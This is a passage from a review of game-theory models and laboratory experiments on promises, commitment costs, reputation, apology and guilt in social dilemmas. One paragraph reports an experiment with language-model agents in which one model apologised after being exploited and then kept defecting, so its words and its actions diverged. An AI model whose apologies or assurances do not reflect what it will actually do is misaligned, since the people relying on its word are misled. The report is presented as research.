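Some restrictions are too expensive however well they work. Even if RESTRICT players can exclude refusers completely, they do better than AVOID players only if

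(r − 1)c > (H(N) × restriction cost + H(N − 1) × ε) / (N − 1).

With r = 3 and ε = 0.25, the restriction can cost up to about 3.3 in a group of five, 5.9 in a group of ten and 10.3 in a group of twenty, because a larger group has more members who can share the cost. AVOID also becomes less practical as groups grow. If 10% of the population refuses, a player's partners all accept 66% of the time in a group of five, but only 14% of the time in a group of twenty.

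A more productive good has a similar effect, because calling off the project then forfeits a larger benefit. Raising r from 3 to 4 in the group of five increases the maximum restriction cost from 3.3 to 5.0. It also allows a leakier restriction, with the break-even ψ rising from about 0.33 to 0.46 at a restriction cost of 0.5.

A weakness of RESTRICT is that its players pay for the agreement even when somebody refuses, whereas AVOID players pay only when everyone accepts. When arranging agreements becomes too expensive, plain defectors therefore replace RESTRICT players, while FREE players replace AVOID players. The paper doesn't compare RESTRICT with intermediate thresholds, which also let a project go ahead after a refusal and have no restriction cost.

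The Montreal Protocol required a minimum membership. It also restricted trade with outsiders, because members couldn't stop them from benefiting from the ozone layer. *Article 4*, also published by UNEP, required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that sanctions on outsiders can make joining a treaty resemble a coordination game, in which each country wants to join if enough others do.

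*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that members didn't have to use these restrictions because the threat was enough. Barrett thinks other countries believed the threat because members had their own reason to carry it out. Without a ban, production of the chemicals could have moved to non-members. RESTRICT players, by contrast, impose the restriction automatically, so the model can't show when such a threat is credible. The treaty's success also doesn't show that trade restrictions were sufficient, since Barrett also credits payments to developing countries and the modest cost of replacing the chemicals.

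### Fines and rewards when players have neighbours

*Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (Flores and Han, 2024) models 10,000 players on a square grid, each belonging to five overlapping groups of five. Each player decides whether to commit, and an agreement forms if the number of commitments reaches a threshold, τ. Nobody proposes the agreement or pays to arrange it, and the group plays the game whether or not one forms. τ is the same for everyone and never changes, whereas F is part of a proposer's strategy and can spread by imitation.

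There are eight strategies, of which four matter most.

| Strategy | Commits? | If an agreement forms | If no agreement forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACD | Yes | Contributes | Defects |
| ADD | Yes | Defects | Defects |
| NDC | No | Defects | Contributes |
| NDD | No | Defects | Defects |

Without fines or rewards, the option to commit usually left cooperation about as common as in the ordinary game on a grid. At thresholds of one or two, only players who refused to commit survived, so agreements never formed. At thresholds of four or five, only players who committed survived, so agreements always formed.

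A threshold of three was the exception. When ACD and NDC players meet in a group of five, whichever type is in the minority exploits the other. One or two ACD players cannot form an agreement, so they defect while the NDC players contribute. If there are three or more, the agreement forms and the NDC players defect. Neither type can eliminate the other, and unconditional defectors find both harder to exploit because both sometimes withhold their contributions. Cooperation then survived at lower values of r than in the ordinary game.

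Flores and Han then added an institution that fines members who commit and defect. The total fine per group is fixed, so a single violator pays five times as much as each of five violators would. Fines made little difference at low thresholds, because the surviving defectors were mostly players who had never committed and so could not be fined. At thresholds of four and five, the defectors who would otherwise have done well were ADD players, and the institution fined them every time an agreement formed. Strong fines and high thresholds together produced the most cooperation, but when fines were weak, cooperation survived in the harshest dilemmas at intermediate thresholds.

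With a threshold of five, some cooperation persisted even at r = 1.1, where contributing is barely worthwhile for the group. The strategies replaced one another in a cycle. ADD players exploited ACD players, and NDD players then replaced ADD players because they paid no fines. Clusters of ACD players then grew at the expense of NDD players. If the fines were too weak, NDD players replaced ADD players so slowly that defection took over. If the fines were strong enough, ADD players died out, which ended the cycle and left ACD players dominant.

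Rewards for members who committed and contributed worked about equally well at every threshold. As in pairs, a defector could escape a fine by refusing to commit but couldn't earn a reward that way. Rewards clearly worked better than fines at low thresholds. At high thresholds the two had similar effects, though fines worked somewhat better at a threshold of four.

With small rewards, cooperation could also fall temporarily as contributions became more productive. With a threshold of two and a reward budget of 0.1 per member, only players who committed survived while r was below 4. Above 4, NDC players could survive without the reward and drove out the ACD players they were exploiting. Agreements then stopped forming, nobody received a reward, and cooperation fell.

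## Theory: reputation, costly signals and repeated agreements

Most everyday promises, such as a plan to meet a friend for coffee, can't be enforced in court. If two selfish strangers lose nothing by making or breaking a promise, it gives them no reason to cooperate. A promise can still be credible if the speaker would lose something else by breaking it, such as her good name or a valuable relationship, or if making it requires a greater sacrifice than a liar would accept.

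### Judging players only by their promises

*Words are not Wind* models promises that, like wedding vows, take effect only if both players make them. Players meet at random in a population of 100, and each encounter has four steps.

1. Each player decides whether to offer a commitment to cooperate.
2. If both offer, they have an agreement. Each pays an arrangement cost, and the whole population learns of the agreement.
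3. Both players cooperate or defect.
4. If there was an agreement, everybody thinks well of a player who cooperated and badly of one who defected. If there was none, opinions stay as they were.

Three rules for offering and three for cooperating make nine strategies.

| | Always defects | Cooperates only under an agreement | Always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never offers | Plain defector | Acts like a plain defector | Unconditional cooperator |
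| Offers only to players she thinks well of | Cautious fake committer | Cautious promise-keeper | Cautious cooperator |
| Offers to everyone | Naive fake committer | Trusting promise-keeper | Trusting cooperator |

The most successful strategy is usually the cautious promise-keeper. Suppose again that the strangers each pay 1 for an agreement, but that observers misread only 1% of the actions they see. About 99% of the population then thinks well of a promise-keeper, and about 1% thinks well of a fake committer. Two cautious promise-keepers reach an agreement 98% of the time and earn 2 from it, or 1.96 on average. A naive fake committer who meets one of them earns 3 from an agreement but gets one only 1% of the time, for an average of 0.03. A bad reputation hurts him by keeping him out of most agreements, rather than by reducing what he earns from each one, as compensation does.

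Plain defectors never enter an agreement, so cautious promise-keepers lose nothing to them, and the arrangement cost only has to be below b − c. In simulations with a 1% error rate, players cooperated more than 70% of the time in nearly all of this range, and without errors they cooperated almost 90% of the time. Cooperation was less common but never disappeared when players imitated each other weakly or mutations were rare.

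Cooperation declined when the benefit (b) was very large relative to the arrangement cost, especially with a 5% error rate. Cautious players lose more from mistaken refusals when the benefit is larger, which helps trusting promise-keepers. With an arrangement cost of 1 and a 1% error rate, a single trusting promise-keeper takes over a cautious population 3.5% of the time at b = 5.5 and 7.2% of the time at b = 9.5. A cautious fake committer then takes over the trusting population about 87% of the time.

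In older models of reputation, observers judge every action, so they may mistake a player who defects against a known cheat for a cheat herself. A rule that excuses her works only if observers share her opinion of her partner, and they may not. In this model, observers need to know only whether there was an agreement. They don't judge a player whose partner turned down her offer. The researchers explain that if observers did, the partner could escape judgment by never committing, and the first player would have no reason to make an offer. The researchers didn't simulate this alternative.

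In the model, everyone trusts everyone else at the start, partly for simplicity and partly because cautious players who all began by distrusting each other would never stop. Random initial opinions would also avoid this problem, because they would allow some agreements to form.

The model also assumes that everybody watches every encounter, and the researchers expect less cooperation if observers miss some. Reputation can help only players whose partners have reason to trust them. In *(Un)Trustworthy pledges and cooperation in social dilemmas*, Goeschl and Soldà (2024) ran an online experiment with groups of three. They varied how trustworthy one player was and whether the other two could see it. Only trustworthy players could use a pledge to gain cooperation.

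### When players report their own record

People who didn't see what a stranger did last time may have to ask her. In *The Evolution of Lying in a Spatially-Explicit Prisoner's Dilemma Model* (Hartvigsen, 2026), players can lie when they answer. They don't make promises, but the model can indicate how much a reputation system depends on honest records.

The 1,600 players live on a 40 × 40 grid whose opposite edges join. Each player meets each of her four neighbours twice, once asking about the neighbour's last move and once answering. The player who asks copies the move that the neighbour reports, a version of tit-for-tat. Judging by the scores, cooperators cooperate when they answer and defectors defect. The payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. After each round, one of the four neighbours replaces each player, with higher scorers more likely to do so. The newcomer inherits the neighbour's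 probability of telling the truth, which mutation sometimes raises or lowers by 0.05.

Hartvigsen started some simulations with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, who all told the truth with the same probability. Truthful cooperators took over when that probability was 0.75, but lying defectors took over when it was 0.65 or when each player's initial truthfulness was random.

The threshold follows from the payoffs. Suppose everyone tells the truth with probability p. When asking, cooperators and defectors do equally well, since both copy what they hear. When answering, a cooperator gets 3 if the neighbour believes she cooperated and 0 otherwise, which averages 3p. A defector gets 5 if he lies and 1 if he tells the truth, which averages 5 − 4p. Cooperators therefore do better if p is above 5/7, or about 0.71. With the strangers' payoffs, the same calculation gives a threshold of 5/8.

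Truthful cooperators end up with 24 points per round and lying defectors with 20. The difference is small because T and S add up to 5, almost as much as the 6 that two cooperators share. In any donation game, a population of lying defectors would earn only half as much as a population of truthful cooperators.

It is unclear whether truthful cooperation would last. Mutations change only a player's truthfulness, so a population of cooperators never produces a defector. Hartvigsen writes both that no newcomer could invade truthful cooperators and that a single lying defector could. The payoffs support the second statement, because such a defector would score 32 points in the first round, while each neighbour would score only 21.

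### Signals that a liar wouldn't pay for

A stranger with no track record might prove her sincerity by spending money. In *Evolution of conditional and unconditional commitment*, Quillien (2020) used a version of the stag hunt to study when this works. Two players each decide whether to stay and work together or to leave. A player who leaves gets a fixed amount, w, whatever the partner does, and a player who stays alone gets nothing. If both stay, each gets what the joint work is worth to her, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 and is known only to her.

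Doubt alone can prevent cooperation in this game. Suppose w is 0.3. If a player thinks her partner will stay whenever the work is worth more than 0.3 to him, she expects him to stay 70% of the time. She should then stay only if it is worth more than 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, to her. He can reason the same way, so she should expect him to stay only 57% of the time, which raises her threshold to 0.53. After three more steps, the threshold is above 1 and nobody stays. Quillien proved that nobody stays in equilibrium whenever w is above one quarter.

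Now suppose each player can first send a gift that costs her 0.05. A player who plans to leave will get 0.3 whether or not her partner believes her, so she would only lose money by sending one. A player who hopes to stay gains if the gift persuades her partner to stay too. If a gift means "I will stay if you have sent one as well", players who value the work at more than 0.38 send gifts, and both players stay in about 38% of encounters instead of none.

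A gift can also mean that the sender will stay whatever she receives. This convention can remain stable with more expensive gifts. If a gift costs 0.05, the conditional meaning is stable up to a w of about 0.55 and the unconditional one up to 0.475. At a cost of 0.2, the limits fall to 0.11 and 0.4. The gift's value to the recipient doesn't affect these results, so burning the money in front of him would work equally well.

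Quillien also simulated 300 players over 25,000 generations. Free signals helped populations escape from a state in which everybody left, but once w exceeded one quarter, they led to much less cooperation than gifts that lowered the giver's payoff by 0.05. Players who planned to leave lost nothing by sending a free signal, so over time the signal stopped indicating who would stay.

Gifts don't make promises credible in a one-shot donation game, because a liar wants to be believed at least as much as an honest player does. In the strangers' game, being believed is worth 4 to a player who plans to defect and 3 to one who plans to cooperate and would otherwise not play. Any gift large enough to deter the defector would also deter the honest player. Repetition can make gifts work. If the players expect ten rounds and the listener stops cooperating after one betrayal, being believed is worth about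 30 to the honest player but still only 4 to the defector, so a gift that costs 5 would deter only the defector.

In the models of paid proposals, proposers pay the arrangement cost to set up an enforceable agreement, not to signal honesty. Honest and dishonest proposers pay the same amount, and cooperation is generally easiest when that amount is close to zero. A gift, by contrast, gives the recipient no information if it costs the giver nothing.

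An expensive wedding could signal that a couple's promise is sincere, or it could give each spouse more to lose by breaking it. *Words are not Wind* suggests that extravagance might help, because cooperation in its model fell when the cost of an agreement was low relative to its benefit. However, players in the model can't choose the cost, and fake committers bear the same cost as everyone else, so it doesn't test sincerity. The paper also suggests that a lavish ceremony makes a promise more public, and so increases what either spouse risks by breaking it.

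An honest signal isn't necessarily costly to its sender. According to *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022), the potential cost of cheating keeps signals honest. Compensation for breaking an agreement is an example, since a player who keeps every agreement never pays it.

### People who can bind themselves

A guilty conscience is another penalty that only liars suffer. Minkler and Miceli took it as given, and in their example liars earned more than players who kept their word. In *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) argue that evolution could still have favoured people with a conscience. An unselfish act reduces a person's fitness, but being the kind of person who will do it can increase fitness because of how others respond. They credit this idea to the economist Robert Frank.

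In the simplest example, the first player has 3 euros, which she can keep or hand over to the second. If she hands them over, they double to 6, and the second player decides how much to return. A selfish second player would return nothing, so the first keeps her money and the second gets nothing. If the first player knows that the second feels bound to return 4 euros, she hands over the money and ends up with 4, while he keeps 2. Returning the money costs him 4 euros, but he would have got nothing if she had expected him to keep it all.

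The argument requires the first player to have some idea of whom she is dealing with. Akdeniz and van Veelen think it is enough if others sometimes recognise a committed person and treat him better for it. They cite an experiment in which people guessed from photographs, better than chance, which players had rejected an unfair offer. But guessing only slightly better than chance may not be enough. In the example with 3 euros, a committed player keeps 2 when somebody trusts him and a selfish one keeps 6, so the committed player does better only if people trust him more than three times as often as they trust the selfish one.

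Players who merely look committed would do best. As they multiply, the signs of commitment become less reliable, but a population without any commitment isn't stable either. Akdeniz and van Veelen therefore expect an endless contest between committed people, pretenders and those trying to tell them apart.

The same reasoning applies to a prisoner's dilemma between players who want to cooperate if their partner does. If they can recognise each other often enough, they can cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else. Each must also expect the other to cooperate this time. A promise could help here, and Frank suggested that making one may activate a person's commitment.

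Akdeniz and van Veelen deliberately leave open how people bind themselves, and point to experiments in which they evidently do. Such experiments are better evidence that people can bind themselves than of why this ability evolved. A rival explanation is that people apply habits from repeated dealings to strangers they will never meet again. Akdeniz and van Veelen reply that people in experiments can tell quite accurately which games are likely to continue.

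### Mistakes, revenge and apology

In a lasting relationship, a selfish player can have good reason to keep a promise even if nobody can recognise her character. Suppose that in the strangers' game another round follows with probability ω, and that a player who has been cheated never cooperates again. A player who cheats in the first round gets 4 and nothing afterwards. A player who keeps the agreement gets 3 in every round, for an expected total of 3/(1 − ω). Keeping the agreement is therefore better if ω is above 1/4. In general, the threshold is c/b.

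This threat becomes a problem when people make mistakes. Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, modelled agreements to cooperate in every round of a repeated donation game. The proposer pays the arrangement cost once. A player who defects, even by accident, pays compensation and ends the agreement. Games last ten rounds on average. If each player accidentally does the opposite of what she intends 1% of the time, an agreement between two honest players lasts about eight and a half rounds. At 10%, it lasts fewer than four.

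The most successful proposers cooperated until the agreement broke down and then defected for the rest of the game. They did better than proposers who stopped playing and usually better than those who switched to tit-for-tat. Although their defection ended cooperation after a mistake, the population still cooperated more than it did without agreements.

Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues then let a player who had defected apologise by paying her partner an amount γ. If the partner also followed the apologising strategy, he forgave her and the agreement continued. Payments larger than c raised cooperation well above the level reached with revenge alone. Smaller payments reduced it below that level, because fake committers could defect and apologise in every round.

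With an error rate of 10%, for example, an honest player defects in 10% of rounds and a fake committer in 90%. The fake committer saves c in an additional 80% of rounds but also pays γ in them, so he does better than the honest player only if γ is below c. The apology works like a costly signal, because a player who means to cooperate seldom has to pay for it.

When the fake committer isn't a proposer himself, the condition without errors is

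γ > c + 3ε/4,

the same as the lower limit on compensation in the one-shot game. This formula charges the arrangement cost ε against a single round. Over ten rounds it matters less, since the proposer pays it only once, and the limit is closer to c.

The apology payment γ can also be too high. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues conclude that it should lie between c and the compensation δ, which were 1 and 4 in their simulations. Apologising strategies did best in that range, but with a 10% error rate they remained the most common up to a γ of about 7. A player may reasonably pay more than δ to save an agreement, because if it ends she also loses the partner's future cooperation.

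When players could choose both how much to offer and how much to demand, those who demanded more than they offered did badly. Apologies mattered most when mistakes were common, and little when cooperation brought only a small net benefit. Free apologies were no better than forgiving everyone automatically, which helped only if the benefit of cooperating was large. A player who refuses to apologise still has to pay compensation, so the model doesn't show that apologies can replace enforcement.

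Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, gave AI agents a similar choice. They told two copies of the same language model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended. Each agent could apologise and take over part of the other's penalty. Each then saw what the other had done and chose whether to cooperate in another round. When one agent had exploited the other, apologies with compensation were followed by mutual cooperation for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 or Mistral Large 3.

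Apologies that did not reduce an agent's payoff were sometimes a poor guide to its behavior. Mistral's model apologized after being exploited, then kept defecting even when its opponent cooperated. But the agents had made no agreement that an apology could repair, and Ufeoshi and colleagues ended each trial after the next choice. An agent therefore could not repeatedly cheat and apologize, which is what makes apologies with little effect on payoff harmful in the evolutionary model.

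## Laboratory experiments with people

A selfish player who meets a stranger only once has no reason to keep a promise that costs nothing to make or break and, in a prisoner's dilemma, no reason to respond to one. Yet many people keep such promises and respond to them. Experimenters have tried to find out whether people keep their promises because they dislike breaking their word, dislike disappointing someone who believed them, or would have cooperated anyway. They have less often studied the costs of arranging or breaking agreements.

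### How much talking helps

Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 45 estimates of the effect of communication on cooperation and found an average effect of 1.01 standard deviations. By a common conversion, that would raise a cooperation rate of 40% to about 81%. An earlier meta-analysis by Sally (1995), of experiments from 1958 to 1992, also found that people cooperate significantly more when they can talk.

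Balliet found a larger effect for face-to-face discussion (1.21) than for written messages (0.46). Starting again from 40%, these would raise cooperation to about 86% and 61%. Most experiments on promises use anonymous written messages, so they probably understate how much a promise can raise cooperation between people who see each other.

Communication also helped more in larger groups. In the evolutionary models of paid proposals, players in larger groups can more easily leave the arrangement cost to others, but talk has no such cost. Whether people in repeated dilemmas talked before or during the game made no significant difference.

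Kitakaji, Hizen and Ohnuma (2025) ran a public goods experiment in which only some members of a group communicated. People who generally care about others' payoffs cooperated more even if they were left out of the conversation, while people who care mainly about their own payoffs cooperated as long as they were included.

None of this isolates the effect of promises, because people who discuss a dilemma face to face can also explain the game to each other, form impressions of each other and come to like each other. Separating the effect of promises from these other influences requires a narrower kind of experiment.

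### A promise to roll a die

Much of the research on promises uses a game that Charness and Dufwenberg introduced in 2006. Player A decides whether to trust player B. If she does, B can keep 14 dollars and leave her with nothing, or take 10 dollars and roll a die for her. She then gets 12 dollars unless the die shows a one. Rolling costs B 4 dollars and gives A 10 on average. If A gets nothing, she can't tell whether B kept the money or she was unlucky.

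Before A decides, B can send her one message in his own words, and many Bs use it to promise to roll. Charness and Dufwenberg found that Bs rolled more often when they could send messages. Bs who thought A expected them to roll were also more likely to do so. Charness and Dufwenberg explained both findings by guilt. B knows that a promise raises A's expectations, and he would feel bad about letting her down.

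Bs' good behavior does not seem to have depended on the experimenter seeing what they did. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* tested this with a double-blind version of the experiment, and the results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, kept B's choice but dropped A's decision to trust. Two players exchanged messages, and the computer then picked one of them to be the dictator, the player who chose for both. Payoffs were in euros.

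This brings the experiment close to the game of the two strangers. Before the computer picks a dictator, each player can expect 10 euros if both would roll, and 7, the average of 14 and nothing, if neither would. If only one would roll, that player can expect 5 and the other 12. Anyone who decides to roll therefore gives up 2 euros on average and brings the partner 5, so the players are in a donation game with c = 2 and b = 5. In the experiment, however, a player already knows that she is the dictator when she has to keep her promise, and she has nothing more to gain from her partner.

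Vanberg first checked that messages work in this game. Without them, 51% of dictators rolled, and with them 74% did.

### Guilt or a given word

Guilt could explain these findings, but so could a dislike of breaking one's word. If B dislikes breaking his word, he will roll after promising to, A will expect him to roll, and he will know that she expects it. His behavior will then correlate with her expectations even though he doesn't care about them.

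To separate the two motives, Vanberg switched participants' partners so that some recipients expected a roll because of a promise made by someone other than the dictator. The main experiment involved 192 students in Jena, who played eight rounds and never met the same person twice.

1. Two players exchange up to four short messages, two from each.
2. The computer picks the dictator, and in half of all pairs it replaces the recipient with one from another pair.
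3. The dictator learns whether there has been a switch. If so, he can read what his new recipient and her previous partner wrote to each other. The recipient learns nothing.
4. The dictator decides whether to roll.

A switched recipient who has received a promise has as much reason to expect a roll as one who hasn't been switched, and the dictator knows it. A dictator who wants to avoid disappointing recipients should therefore treat both alike, while one who only wants to keep his own word has no reason to roll for a switched recipient.

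*Promises and partner-switch* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa, 2023) later added the same switch to the original game, in which A first decides whether to trust B and only B sends a message. In this experiment, 226 students in Rome played ten rounds. The table shows how often the player with the choice rolled in each experiment.

| Player with the choice | Recipient | Jena, messages both ways | Rome, one message from B |
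|---|---|---|---|
| Promised to roll | The person he promised | 73% | 74% |
| Promised to roll | A new partner with a promise from someone else | 54% | 70% |
| Promised to roll | A new partner without a promise | 52% | 59% |
| Made no promise | The person he wrote to | 52% | 29% |
| Made no promise | A new partner with a promise from someone else | 54% | 31% |
| Made no promise | A new partner without a promise | 56% | 39% |

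In Vanberg's experiment in Jena, dictators kept 73% of the promises they had made to their own partner. When they were switched to a recipient who had a promise from someone else, they cooperated only 54% of the time. The difference was in the same direction in all six sessions. Dictators believed that the two kinds of recipient expected almost the same of them (0.80 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1). Switched dictators also recognised that recipients with a promise expected more than those without one, yet they treated the two groups about equally. Vanberg concluded that people want to keep their own word and that guilt over the partner's expectations doesn't explain the effect of promises.

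A switch also separates the dictator from the person he has just chatted with, so its effect might come from attachment to that person. But dictators who had made no promise rolled about as often for their original partner as for a new one. This is some evidence against attachment, though it rests on only 75 decisions with an original partner.

The effect is moderate. More than half of the dictators rolled even for someone they had promised nothing. The promise seems to have changed the behavior of roughly one dictator in five, and about one in four broke it.

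In Rome, by contrast, students who had made a promise rolled almost as often for a new partner who had received someone else's promise (70%) as for the person they had promised (74%). They rolled less often (59%) for a new partner who had received no promise, who they thought expected less. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues therefore found support for guilt as a motive, but none for a wish to keep one's own word.

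The Rome figures also depend on who chooses to promise. With new partners who had no promise from anyone, players who had promised still rolled 59% of the time, compared with 39% for players who had not. This gap can't come from a promise to the recipient or from her expectations. Most likely, people who intended to cooperate were more willing to promise it. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues report that Ismayilov and Potters go further and argue that promises don't make people trustworthy at all, and that cooperators simply send more of them.

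No such gap appeared in Jena, where 79% of players promised, compared with 47% in Rome. When nearly everyone promises, the few who don't are not necessarily unusually selfish. The Jena result fits Minkler and Miceli's model, in which liars promise as readily as honest players.

Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that the two experiments disagreed about guilt because they studied different things. Only one player could promise in Rome, whereas in Jena both could, and either might turn out to need the other's favour, so they could agree to roll if chosen. People may feel bound by such an agreement for reasons largely unrelated to what the partner expects. An earlier experiment by three of the same researchers and a colleague stayed close to the Jena game but switched partners either 25% or 75% of the time. It also favoured a preference for keeping one's word over guilt as the explanation,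 so the Jena result does not rest on a single sample.

### Promises that the partner returns

In *Promises or Agreements?* (2022), Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues tested the idea about deals directly. They used the Jena game with another 192 students and sorted the conversations by who had promised. Both players promised to roll in 51% of conversations, only one did in 27%, and neither did in 22%.

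| Conversation | Dictator rolls for the original partner |
|---|---|
| Both promised | 59% |
| Only the dictator promised | 43% |
| Only the recipient promised | 34% |
| Neither promised | 25% |

Mutual promises are the closest thing in these experiments to an accepted commitment proposal. They cost nothing to make or break, and people kept them 59% of the time. With an unreturned promise, the rate was 43%, which was not significantly higher than the 25% among dictators whose conversation contained no promise. However, with only 42 unreturned promises, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

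Self-selection could explain part of this pattern, since friendly people may be better at getting a promise in return. Switching partners helps address this problem too. Dictators who had reached an agreement with one person, and then faced a new partner who had reached one with somebody else, rolled only 40% of the time. This 19-point drop is the same as in Vanberg's experiment, even though students in the later experiment cooperated less overall.

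Di Bartolomeo and colleagues describe a dictator's conscience as a cost, m, that he bears if he keeps the 14. Rolling would leave him with 10, so he rolls if m is above 4. In the theory of paid proposals, compensation for a broken promise has to be larger than c even when agreements are free to arrange. In this experiment, the equivalent of c is 4, and an agreement alone raised the cost of defecting above that for about a fifth of dictators. Another 40% would apparently have rolled even without an agreement.

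Minkler and Miceli had to assume that players lose something by breaking a promise, and these experiments indicate that many people do. It is unclear how widely the result applies, because the players were students and rolling cost them 2 to 4 euros in the one round that the experimenters paid out. Contestants on television game shows have had to decide whether to keep their promises with far more money at stake.

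### Expectations can still matter

Ederer and Stremitzer (2017), in *Promises and expectations*, objected that a dictator may feel responsible for a recipient's expectations only if he raised them himself, and that switching partners pairs him with someone whose expectations another player raised. To test this, they had to change what a recipient expected while leaving the promise between the two players intact.

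In one experiment, 280 students in Los Angeles played a version of the die game in which the dictator might be unable to help the recipient. The dictator first sends a message. The recipient then either stays in or opts out, and if she opts out, each player gets 2 dollars. If she stays in, both players learn whether the dictator has a 5/6 or a 1/6 chance of being able to give her anything. Only the dictator finds out whether he actually can.

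If the dictator is able to help the recipient, he chooses among five levels of generosity. At the top level he gives up 4 dollars and she gets 12, and at the bottom he keeps everything. A recipient who fully trusts him expects 10 dollars when the chance that he can help is 5/6, and only 2 dollars when it is 1/6. A dictator who can help has made the same promise and faces the same choice in both cases, but breaking the promise would disappoint her more when the chance was 5/6.

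Dictators who had promised gave an average of 7.08 dollars to recipients with high expectations and 6.48 dollars to those with low ones, a small but highly significant difference. When dictators had not sent a promise, the corresponding differences were smaller and not significant.

Ederer and Stremitzer conclude that people are averse to disappointing others mainly when they have made them a promise. The evidence that expectations matter after a promise is stronger than the evidence that they matter mainly then. Dictators chose whether to promise, and those who did may already have been more sensitive to guilt. The effect of expectations was significantly larger after a promise than after silence, but not significantly larger than after messages that contained no promise. Each dictator also made a choice for both cases, which may have encouraged some to give different answers, although Ederer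 and Stremitzer cite a similar result from an experiment in which each person faced only one case.

In the simplest version of the model, a dictator who has promised feels guilt of γ for every dollar the recipient gets below what she expected. Giving her another dollar costs him about 33 cents, since 4 dollars from him become 12 for her. He should therefore give her what she expects if γ is above one third, and nothing otherwise. He never has a reason to give more than she expects.

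This limits how much guilt can explain. A recipient who knows that the chance is only 1/6 can't expect more than 2 dollars, so guilt about her payoff would never lead a dictator to give more than 3 dollars, the smallest amount above zero that he could choose. Yet dictators who had promised gave 6.48 dollars in this case. Either they had other reasons, such as generosity or a wish to keep their word, or they felt guilty about breaking the promise the recipient was counting on rather than about the money.

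The comparison with other messages supports the same conclusion. Dictators who had promised gave 2.16 dollars more than those who hadn't, while the change in expectations changed giving by only 60 cents. The larger figure also reflects differences between people who chose to promise and those who didn't, so it is an upper estimate of the effect of promising.

Ederer and Stremitzer also estimated how strongly individuals feel guilt, using 104 dictators who had promised in some rounds but not in others. Slightly under half showed no sign of guilt. About a quarter felt it so strongly that they gave at least what they thought the recipient expected, and the rest were in between.

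Their account explains why guilt seemed to play no part in the Jena experiment, where switched dictators had promised the new recipient nothing. It fits the Rome experiment less well, because players there responded to a promise that somebody else had made. Together, the experiments support both motives. People are reluctant to break their own word, especially once their partner has also made a promise, and at least some of them also mind disappointing a partner who is relying on their word.

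### Promises from a menu

In all of these experiments, people wrote their own messages. Charness and Dufwenberg then repeated their trust game with a single prewritten promise, which B could send or withhold. In *Broken Promises* (2008), they report that these bare promises were much less effective. In later accounts of this result, Ederer and Stremitzer describe the effects as small, while Di Bartolomeo and colleagues write that bare promises changed neither beliefs nor behavior.

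The result agrees with Charness's prisoner's dilemma in Barcelona, where most players announced cooperation on a form but few of them then cooperated. A promise can still be credible when most people make one. In Vanberg's experiment, 79% of the messages contained a promise, and dictators kept nearly three quarters of the promises they had made to their current partner.

The wording may explain the different results. Someone who writes a promise has to choose the words and perhaps give a reason, which may make the promise feel more like her own. Ticking a box takes no thought, and players may see it as another move in the game. The experiments don't settle this, and the games also differed. In Barcelona the sender risked being exploited if she kept her word, while in the die game nobody could exploit B once it was his turn to choose.

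Signals in evolutionary models consist of a single yes or no, so they resemble prewritten promises more than messages that people write themselves. The failure of free signals in well-mixed populations therefore matches how people behave when they make prewritten promises better than how they behave in conversation.

Having the option to promise can also change what silence means. In a further experiment with prewritten messages, Di Bartolomeo and colleagues found that players who stayed silent treated their silence as permission to be selfish.

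### Do partners believe a promise?

People are more likely to trust a partner who has made a promise. In Rome, 76% of A players trusted B after a promise, compared with 49% without one. Their greater trust was justified, since Bs who had promised their partner rolled 74% of the time, while the others rolled 29% of the time. In Los Angeles, 7% of recipients took the safe 2 dollars after a promise, compared with 13% after other messages and 22% after no message.

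Ederer and Stremitzer also measured the players' stated expectations. They paid recipients for guessing how generous the dictator would be if he could help, and paid dictators for guessing what the recipient had guessed. The table shows these guesses as a share of the full $12, averaged over the two levels of reliability.

| Message | Recipients expected | Dictators thought they expected | Dictators gave |
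|---|---|---|---|
| Promise | 32% | 68% | 56% |
| Other message | 24% | 51% | 38% |
| None | 23% | 54% | 38% |

A promise raised recipients' expectations by about 8 or 9 percentage points, but dictators who had promised gave 18 points more than those who had not. Recipients therefore trusted promises too little, and they also underestimated how much dictators who had made no promise would give. Dictators, by contrast, thought recipients expected roughly twice as much as they really did, and even more than dictators gave on average.

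According to the theory of guilt, a dictator who feels guilty about disappointing his partner responds to what he thinks she expects. Dictators in this experiment overestimated what recipients expected, so some of their guilt was unfounded. They might have given less if they had known how little recipients expected.

The recipients' guesses are also hard to reconcile with their decisions. After a promise, they expected 34% of the full amount when the dictator was likely to be able to help and 29% when he was unlikely to be. Adjusted for how often he would be able to help, these guesses are worth 3.40 and 0.58 dollars, or 1.99 on average. That is no better than the safe 2 dollars, yet 93% of recipients stayed in. The guesses of those who stayed in after silence were worth only about 1.37 dollars. Based on what dictators actually gave after a promise, staying in was worth about 3.49 dollars.

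Recipients may have trusted dictators more than their guesses indicated. They may also have stayed in out of kindness, since a dictator got only 2 dollars if the recipient left and at least 10 if she stayed. Either way, stated expectations and trusting behavior are different measures, and an experiment that reports only one can mislead readers about whether people believe promises.

Dictators in Jena also thought that messages greatly raised recipients' expectations. In his preliminary comparison, Vanberg asked dictators what they thought recipients expected. On the scale from 0 to 1, the average answer was 0.45 without messages and 0.92 with them. The actual rate of rolling rose much less, from 51% to 74%.

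To decide correctly whether to enter an agreement, a player only needs to judge whether her partner's chance of keeping his promise is above or below the threshold c/b. In the Jena game this threshold is 2/5, so an honest player gains from an exchange of free promises if her partner keeps his at least 40% of the time. The actual rates of 73% and 59% are well above that. A recipient as pessimistic as those in Los Angeles would estimate the chance at below 40% and refuse a deal that would, on average, have benefited her.

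### Later rounds

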